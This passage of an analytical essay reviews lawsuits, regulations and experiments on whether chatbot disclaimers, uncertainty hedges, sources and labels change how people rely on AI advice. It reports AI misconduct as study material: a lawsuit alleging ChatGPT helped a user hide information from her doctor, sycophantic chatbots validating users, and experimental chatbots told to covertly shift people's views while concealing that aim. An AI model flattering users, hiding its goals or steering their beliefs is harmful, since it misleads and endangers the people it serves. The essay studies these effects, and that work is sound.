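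OpenAI's success against Walters doesn't help it much here either. That case depended partly on whether a reader would take a statement as fact, while a product liability case can depend on whether the product was unsafe. A warning is a good defence against the claim that a company failed to warn, but a weaker one against the claim that it could have designed the product more safely, and the parents allege that OpenAI put user growth ahead of safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a further argument, that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI may reply that ChatGPT isn't legally a product, or that Wan chose to ignore advice to see her doctor.

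The suit joins others that a California judge brought together on 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two more complaints from 2026 concern health advice. In May, a family sued over a son's overdose, and OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In the other, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

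### What the research label buys in Europe

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but excludes testing in real-world conditions.

A laboratory that studies a chatbot with its own staff is probably exempt. A public release makes the second exemption very hard to use, because the system is then either in service or being tested in the real world. The first exemption requires research to be the "sole" purpose, and it no longer is if visitors come for advice and the company also wants publicity or future customers. Calling the system a research preview doesn't change this, and neither does giving it away, because the Act counts a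 system as on the market when a company supplies it in the course of commercial activity, even free of charge. ChatGPT as OpenAI launched it in 2022 would most likely fall outside both exemptions. A non-profit laboratory's demo is harder to classify, particularly if the laboratory uses it only to collect data for a study.

Losing the exemption does not automatically bring heavy duties, because the Act's strictest rules apply to listed high-risk uses and the most capable general models. For a simple chatbot, the main consequence is Article 50, for which the Act sets a start date of 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, as it usually is for a site called Delphi or ChatGPT. The article does not require a warning that the answers may be wrong. It would not have helped Blake Lemoine,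 who knew that LaMDA was software, or Wan.

Some American states prescribe the notice in more detail:

- New York requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation.
- California requires such a notice for companion chatbots when a reasonable person could be misled, and a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors.
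- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks.
- California also requires clinics that send patients AI-written medical messages to label them and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read the message first.

The rule for clinics is the most useful of these to someone seeking advice because it gives the patient a way to check the message and rewards clinics for having a professional catch mistakes before the patient sees them. The other rules correct a misunderstanding that few users of a well-known chatbot have.

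### Protecting the maker and protecting the user

Judge Cason counted OpenAI's repeated disclaimers in its favour without asking how many users had checked an answer because of them. In a trial with medical students, ChatGPT's warning line did not measurably change how far they followed its diagnoses, but the same line could still have helped OpenAI in court. A company that wants legal protection therefore has good reason to put the same broad warning on every page and to keep a record that each user saw it.

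Users would probably gain more from a rare warning about a specific danger, such as stopping a medicine that prevents seizures. But the system must recognise the danger to give that warning, and a company whose system can do so may find it harder to explain in court why the conversation continued. Legal advice could therefore lead a cautious company to choose the vaguer notice. The law can also have the opposite effect, as with the California rule for clinics, which waives the label once a professional has read the message.

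Wan's parents are seeking damages and a court order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice. A more prominent disclaimer would do little to meet that demand. They say the chatbot sometimes told Wan to see her doctor, but then helped her hide information from the doctor.

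## Experiments on whether warnings change what people do

In the releases described so far, nobody compared visitors who saw a warning with similar visitors who did not. In experiments, researchers make that comparison by choosing at random who sees the warning. General warnings had little measurable effect on decisions in most of these experiments, but several were too small or too artificial to rule out a useful effect.

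### From seeing a warning to acting on it

For a warning to prevent a mistake, a person has to notice it, understand it, check the answer because of it, and change the decision if the check reveals an error. Some people fail to take each step. Suppose 80% of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, 30% of those check a wrong answer, and half of those who check find the error and change their decision. If nobody would have checked otherwise, the warning prevents about 10% of the mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1), although nearly two thirds of users understood it. A warning can also make people distrust the answer without checking it.

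Researchers usually measure only what participants decide. All 18 studies listed in Blanchard and colleagues' review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a warning makes no difference in an experiment, the reason is often unclear. Participants may have overlooked the warning, or read it and had no way to check the answer.

The few studies that asked whether people noticed a warning got very different results. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 60 people used a chatbot that put advertising into its answers, with a disclosure modelled on the one in Google's search results. Twenty-nine of them neither noticed nor clicked the disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), the AI label consisted of a card before the chat and a permanent banner, and 97.8% of the people shown it recalled it. But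 29.5% of a group with no label also remembered one, so asking people afterwards somewhat overstates how many noticed.

### ChatGPT's standard warning and 186 medical students

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the most familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student was given three cases, written so that the symptoms fitted two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, the student received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other and could switch. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

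Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. With a baseline of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32%. The results are therefore compatible with the warning halving or doubling the rate of switching, so "fail" in the title is too strong.

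A larger trial could have narrowed this range. Researchers need about 680 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%. If the two groups were equal in size, Kiyak and colleagues had about 280 decisions in each, and these were not all independent because each student made three.

The students also trusted ChatGPT little to begin with. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 that an earlier meta-analysis had found for advice in general. With only two options, a student either switched or didn't, so this figure is the share who switched. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. That is plausible, but it means they tested the warning on people who mostly didn't need it. Other medical students are easier to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic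 accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novices, found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy.

Because both diagnoses fitted each case, switching was not clearly a mistake, so the trial did not measure overreliance.

The warning may have made some students think harder about advice they were going to reject anyway. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

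### A disclaimer tested on right and wrong advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with known answers, so they could count how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. Each of 400 people recruited online answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right about half the time.

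A control group saw plain advice, and three other groups saw it in a modified form:

- with a disclaimer at the end, which asked readers to verify the information and adapt it to their problem
- with highlighting on the words the model had been less certain of when it wrote them
- with the reasoning but not the answer, which readers had to work out themselves.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The ratio in the last column is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

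| Logic questions | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 66% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 1.62* |
| Highlighting | 38%* | 52% | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 37%* | 58% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced overreliance most, but people in those groups also followed less of the right advice, though not significantly less. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance. Overreliance fell from 56% to 44% with the disclaimer, but this result was right at the threshold (*p* = 0.05), and Bo and colleagues did not count it as significant.

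This is the best result for a plain disclaimer in any of these experiments, but it is fragile. The improvement in the ratio had a *p*-value of 0.04, which a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise to 0.12 because three interventions were tested on the same questions. None of the three groups gave significantly more accurate final answers than the control group.

The disclaimer helped less with the jar estimates. In this task people could move part of the way towards the advice, so the result depends on how far they had to move to count as following it. Advice was counted as "bad" if it was no closer to the truth than the person's own first estimate.

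| Jar estimates: moved towards the advice | Bad advice followed, plain / disclaimer | Good advice followed, plain / disclaimer | Ratio, plain / disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 85% / 78% | 91% / 91% | 1.07 / 1.17 |
| More than half way | 61% / 53% | 80% / 74% | 1.32 / 1.38 |
| Almost all the way | 32% / 21%* | 47% / 39% | 1.45 / 1.91 |

Fewer people adopted a bad estimate outright when they saw the disclaimer, but the ratio did not improve significantly at any of the three thresholds. The jar results therefore give some evidence that the disclaimer reduced overreliance, but no evidence that it helped people judge which advice to follow.

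The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so it could only work by making them think again. A disclaimer might have more effect on people who can look something up, or less on people who haven't tried the question themselves. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that making everyone answer alone first may already have reduced overreliance, and most people don't do that before asking a chatbot for advice.

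### Distrusting AI and still believing the article

Lower trust in AI does not necessarily protect people from believing a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 Americans read an article. Most read a misleading case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote most of the text, which in the second experiment included invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general and how much they agreed with claims like those in the article.

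| What readers saw besides the article | General trust in AI | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's one-line warning, after it | No significant change | No significant change |
| A 174-word explanation of why AI text can be false, before it | Lower | No significant change |
| A longer explanation (301 words), before it | Lower | No significant change |
| A 77-word correction of the article, after it | No significant change | Lower |
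| The longer explanation and the correction | Lower | Lower, and no longer distinguishable from zero |

The warning that lowered trust was a long passage that few makers would put on a demo. The one-line disclaimer did not significantly affect either outcome.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became suspicious but did not know enough about economics to find the flaws. The correction gave them that knowledge. But the difference between explaining and correcting is less clear than it looks in the table. The longer explanation reduced the article's influence by *d* = 0.25 (*p* = 0.07) and the correction reduced it by *d* = 0.36 (*p* = 0.008), and these two effects did not differ significantly.

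A correction is also much harder to provide than a warning, because the maker of a public demo doesn't know in advance which answers will be wrong. The researchers knew the article was misleading because they had asked for a misleading one.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment in which they showed people genuine text and text with small or large hallucinations. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect the hallucinations without significantly lowering their belief in the genuine text, as a good warning should. However, the participants were asked to judge whether the text was true. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people trying to get something done seldom ask this unless prompted, so the warning may have helped readers who were already looking for errors.

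### Warnings in conversations about personal conflicts

The experiment closest to personal advice concerned sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the whole conversation, and a control group saw none. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with users who were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

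The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two fuller warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust, and made people a little less likely to want to use it again. But they didn't make people significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. Their data support this less firmly than the title suggests. Before the study, they chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter and planned to call a warning ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two fuller warnings reached improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so that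 result is inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. The estimated effects on this belief (0.08 and 0.09) were also not much smaller than some of the effects on trust. The results suggest that the warnings had at most a small influence on people's judgment of their own behaviour.

Even a small effect could justify a banner on a page with a million visitors, because a banner costs almost nothing. But the chatbot would keep most of its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues argue for changing the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side.

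### The claim that disclaimers raise trust

Some critics of disclaimers argue that people trust a system more when it admits its limits, because it seems more honest. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, calls this a transparency paradox. In that study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or at the top, or had none.

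The evidence for the paradox comes from comments that participants wrote at the end. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings do not show the paradox. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them, and participants trusted the texts about AI slightly less than those about medicine. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, hardly less than the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who did see one.

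Two much larger experiments found no such increase in trust. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the plain label did not change trust and the fuller warnings lowered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested 1,500 British adults and found that an AI label did not raise their warmth towards a chatbot by more than about five points out of 100.

Neither experiment used the standard warning that answers may be wrong, so they don't show how that wording affects trust. Spearing and colleagues tested it with about 100 people in each group and found no significant change in trust. Disclaimers may still reassure some readers, as the comments in Todkar's study suggest, but there is no good evidence that they raise trust on average.

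### Telling people what to watch for

A warning might do more if it gave people information they did not already have. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy. The bot had instructions to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the bot as an AI. Almost everyone had realised without the label that they were talking to an AI. When the label also quoted the bot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

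Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested even more specific warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface labelled individual replies as manipulative, highlighted the wording and explained the tactic, such as flattery or false urgency. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. People's beliefs shifted 78% less towards that goal with the interface than without it.

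These large effects come from exposing a hidden motive, which the researchers could reveal because they had given the chatbots their aims. The makers of an honest prototype have no hidden motive to disclose, and their users' main problem is ordinary error. Less persuasion is also not always better, because some of the policy bot's arguments may have been sound. As with ChatGPT and the medical students, these experiments measured influence without separating good advice from bad.

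For ordinary errors, the nearest equivalent is a description of where the system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person labelled 30 items. One group worked alone, and a second had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third had the same help, plus a note on ten items of a kind the AI often got wrong. A note might give the AI's accuracy on that type of item as 20%.

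The original results are weaker than the summary by Blanchard and colleagues, which reports better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks. On the reviews and the birds, people with AI and notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people with AI and no notes, the comparison that isolates the effect of the notes. On the satellite images, there was no significant difference overall. The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker, which people could tell apart on their own but got wrong when they followed the AI. People with the notes did well on both. Each group had only about 25 people per task, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

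The fake reviews show that even a precise warning can be hard to act on. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong on seven of the ten items with notes and one of the other 20. Someone who did the opposite of what it advised on the ten items with notes and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). The AI alone got 22 right (73%), and participants averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it.

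Specific warnings are promising, but the evidence that they help with ordinary errors is limited. To write them, the maker also has to find out where the system fails. Meta had some of this information for Galactica but left it in the model card.

### Attention to repeated warnings

People tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review of research on control rooms and similar workplaces, cites a study by Kim and Wogalter in which fixed safety signs in industrial workplaces failed to hold attention over time. Kim and Wogalter recommended changing the signs occasionally.

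People probably get used to a line under a chat box too, but these experiments hardly test this, because most lasted a few minutes. Bo and colleagues showed their disclaimer at most four times and warn that its effect may not last. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give the same warning about the effect of revealing a chatbot's aims. Habituation might also help explain why Bo and colleagues' disclaimer seemed to have an effect while ChatGPT's did not, though nobody has compared the two directly. Many of the medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's warning before the trial began, whereas Bo and colleagues' disclaimer was new and came at the end of the advice itself.

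In the longest test, reported in *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension sent each exchange to a second language model, which looked for problems such as possible hallucination, overconfidence or flattery. In the first week the extension only recorded the problems, and in the second it displayed a flag under the reply. The model flagged 44% of the 3,503 replies in the second week.

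Nearly all participants said they became more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they behaved. One person reported putting less emotion into prompts after seeing how often the chatbot used flattery. Every participant saw the flags in the second week, so there was no comparison group, and a small effect would be hard to detect among 45 people.

The study also cannot show how quickly attention fades, because the researchers paid people a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to keep looking. In normal use, people would have less reason to look, especially if many flags seemed unnecessary. When Elangovan and colleagues tested the flagging system on 100 conversations, it agreed with their judgment about whether there was a problem 75% of the time. A second person agreed with them 71% of the time, so even careful readers often disagree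 about what deserves a warning.

Sharma and colleagues propose putting a disclaimer in every medical answer and varying its wording with the question. People could become habituated to these disclaimers too. Varying the wording might slow that, but nobody has tested whether it would.

### What the experiments leave untested

No published study appears to have randomly varied the warning on a live public demo of a research prototype. Elangovan and colleagues came closest, but they studied finished commercial products and a warning from a third party. The other experiments paid people to complete an assigned task. Visitors to Delphi or BlenderBot 3 came out of curiosity, to provoke the system or occasionally with a real problem, and they could leave whenever they liked. Someone with a real problem has more to lose from a wrong answer than a paid participant, so they might check more carefully,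 but they might also be too upset to check.

These experiments also left out several safeguards that makers used. None tested whether making people tick a box before their first question, as Delphi and BlenderBot 3 did, changes how they treat the answers. None measured what a warning does for people who see only a screenshot without it, or followed users for months to see whether those who had seen a warning made better decisions about their health or relationships.

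A popular demo would have enough visitors to reveal effects too small for the existing trials to detect. Detecting a fall from 15% to 14% in the share of people who follow the advice takes about 20,000 people in each group. Delphi probably had enough visitors for AI2 to test several wordings at once. Measuring the outcome would have been difficult. A website can log what visitors type and click but not what they do after they close the page, so AI2 would have had to ask some of them later.

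## Experiments on framing, sources and moral advice

Besides adding a general warning, makers can change what they call the adviser or how they word its answers. The Delphi team, for example, replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates". Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on factual questions. On moral questions, they have mainly measured whether people follow the advice.

### The same advice from ChatGPT and from a moral adviser

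*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) examines whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because of its arguments. American participants considered the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before judging whether the push was right, they read an answer ChatGPT had written in December 2022.

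Participants saw an answer that recommended either sacrificing one person to save five or not doing so. Some also saw ChatGPT's argument, while others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, or to a moral adviser. They analysed the judgments of the 1,269 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

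| Adviser and form of advice | Judged the push right after advice for it | Judged it right after advice against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The argument made no measurable difference. A system like Delphi, which gave verdicts without reasons, may therefore be as influential as one that argues. Because everyone in the experiment received advice, the results show how much people given opposite recommendations differed, but they can't show how far either recommendation moved people from their own view.

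Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was about as influential as the moral adviser. They found no significant differences when they compared the four versions separately for each recommendation. Combining the two recommendations suggests that the label mattered a little. Opposite advice left people about 58 points apart when it came from a moral adviser and about 49 when it came from ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for that nine-point difference runs from roughly zero to 19 points.

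*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers and the source of the transcripts, reported a similar result. The difference was 55 points for advice attributed to a moral adviser (72% against 17%) and 38 points for advice attributed to ChatGPT (63% against 25%). Naming the chatbot thus seems to have reduced the influence of its advice by between a sixth and a third.

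That is the best available estimate of the effect that relabelling a moral-judgment system could have. Replacing an oracle's name with a plain description might slightly reduce the influence of its verdicts, but most of that influence would remain. The effect could be even smaller on a public website, because the 2025 experiment excluded people who misidentified the adviser, and some website visitors never notice who the adviser is supposed to be.

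Among participants who followed advice that came with an argument, ratings of ChatGPT's moral authority averaged 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.19 for the moral adviser. Yet they rated the same advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people took the advice to escape a hard choice and then justified doing so by finding the advice plausible.

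A simpler explanation is that people who doubt an adviser's authority may follow only advice they already find plausible, so those who followed ChatGPT would be a more convinced group. Consistent with this, the plausibility gap shrinks from 0.52 to 0.19 points when the ratings include people who rejected the advice.

Other experiments suggest limits to this influence. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making mistakes were more easily influenced. Trust in AI made no difference, which is a problem for any safeguard that works by lowering trust.

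Participants also have nothing at stake when they judge an imaginary trolley case. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real incentives.

### A chatbot with instructions to change people's views

A conversation gives a chatbot more chances to influence someone than a single verdict does. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

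After rating four of the misdeeds, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to shift their rating without revealing that aim. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted with a second chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each misdeed again straight after the chat, and 47 participants did so again about two weeks later.

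| Average immorality rating | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (control) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers report effect sizes (*d*) of 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversations and 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later, which would be very large. Dividing the changes in the table by the standard deviation of the ratings gives smaller figures, about 0.6 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness right after the conversations, and about 0.7 and 0.95 two weeks later. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the further changes after the first day were not significant.

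The immediate effect is probably real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker. Because the first rating decided which way the chatbot argued, some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average when people repeat a test. To check this, Teng and colleagues split the control misdeeds into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat. But two weeks later, ratings in the high group had also fallen significantly, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the lasting leniency.

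The control conversations also avoided the misdeeds. Discussing a case for five minutes with a neutral partner might itself make extreme ratings more moderate, and this design cannot separate that effect from persuasion. A larger study would need a control chatbot that discussed the same cases without trying to change anyone's mind. The measured effect was also narrow, since the persuasive chatbot had no consistent influence on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

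Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their opinion.

Delphi's makers were not trying to move visitors in a chosen direction, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of an honest prototype. It provides more evidence about a proposed alternative to verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that such systems should help people reflect and question their assumptions, and not act as authorities. The Hong Kong chatbot looked much like this, since its instructions described it as a neutral "dialogue coach" that should raise considerations through questions. A system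 can therefore steer people even if it asks questions and avoids verdicts.

### How people rate AI advice against human advice

People often rate AI advice highly when they don't know where it came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without being told the source. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure.

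*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* used twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants with experience of ethical decisions compared the usefulness of his answers and GPT-4's. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that participants would be less likely to judge the answers by their style.

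In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated answers by GPT-4 and by experts to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. They rated GPT-4's answers as comparable to the experts' or better, and could not tell which were which. They gave higher ratings for scientific quality and empathy to answers they thought an expert had written. This could be a bias towards experts, as the researchers suggest, but the clinicians may also have guessed that the answers they preferred came from experts.

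These ratings measure whether advice reads well. In a newspaper column, the reader has already written out the problem and the adviser answers once, so the format doesn't test for the weakness that Bean and colleagues found when patients left out symptoms. High ratings also make framing harder, because visitors see few signs that a prototype can be wrong when it writes like a good columnist.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

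Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of expressing doubt in the answer itself. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an invented search engine called "AI system A", and everyone could look things up. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

One group saw plain AI answers. In two other groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. A fourth group had no AI. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain answers.

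| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

People answered more accurately when the system expressed doubt in the first person, and the gain came from questions that the system got wrong. On those questions, people who saw answers without any expressed doubt were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. Expressing doubt closed only part of that gap. The group without AI also did best overall, which is unsurprising because the system was right only half the time.

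The study provides only weak evidence that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt, although it is often cited as showing this. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw plain answers, but the two groups that saw doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When the researchers compared answers that expressed doubt with plain answers within each group, impersonal doubt had the larger effect.

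| Answered correctly | First-person group: plain / doubtful answer | Impersonal group: plain / doubtful answer |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 43.6% / 52.0% | 32.8% / 48.0% |
| System right | 92.2% / 89.2% | 94.8% / 83.1% |

One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" made people wary of the whole system, including answers that expressed no doubt. When the system was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group got 43.6% right, about ten points more than those who saw only plain answers. They were also less willing to use the system again. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Those who saw first-person doubt more often attributed it to the system's limits, while those who saw impersonal doubt more often attributed it to hard questions or conflicting information.

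Doubt also hurt people's performance when the system was right. With impersonal doubt, people scored 15.2 points higher when the system was wrong and 11.7 points lower when it was right. If those figures held elsewhere, hedging answers at random would help overall only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, the limit would be about 74%. Both limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis.

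The way a model expresses confidence can strongly affect whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could accept a model's answer or look it up. They relied on the model 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after a phrase that admitted some uncertainty and offered a guess, 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the overall range is too wide to be due to chance.

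### Explanations and sources

Galactica's invented references raised the question of whether real ones help readers catch mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

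The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. They give the share of questions people would get right if the system were right 50% or 90% of the time and people followed it as readily as in the experiment.

| Added to the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct if system is 50% right | Correct if system is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
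| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the system's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources made them follow right answers more and wrong ones less, as a safeguard should. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. With an accurate system, though, people would do better with both than with sources alone, because the explanation persuades them to accept answers that are usually right.

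People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Someone who asks about a subject they know would probably resist wrong answers more.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. This difference probably overstates the benefit of opening a source, since more careful people may be more likely to do so. The sources were also real pages with mostly accurate information, whereas references like Galactica's could have made a false answer look well supported.

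Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers had not planned which explanations would contain contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Delphi's verdicts were too short to contain contradictions, although visitors could find contradictions between verdicts by asking related questions.

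Explanations had an effect here but not in the footbridge experiment. An explanation of a fact can tell readers something they didn't know, but most people can think of the arguments about the footbridge for themselves. Sources would also help less with a moral verdict, because nobody can look up whether it is right.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether this would help readers. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

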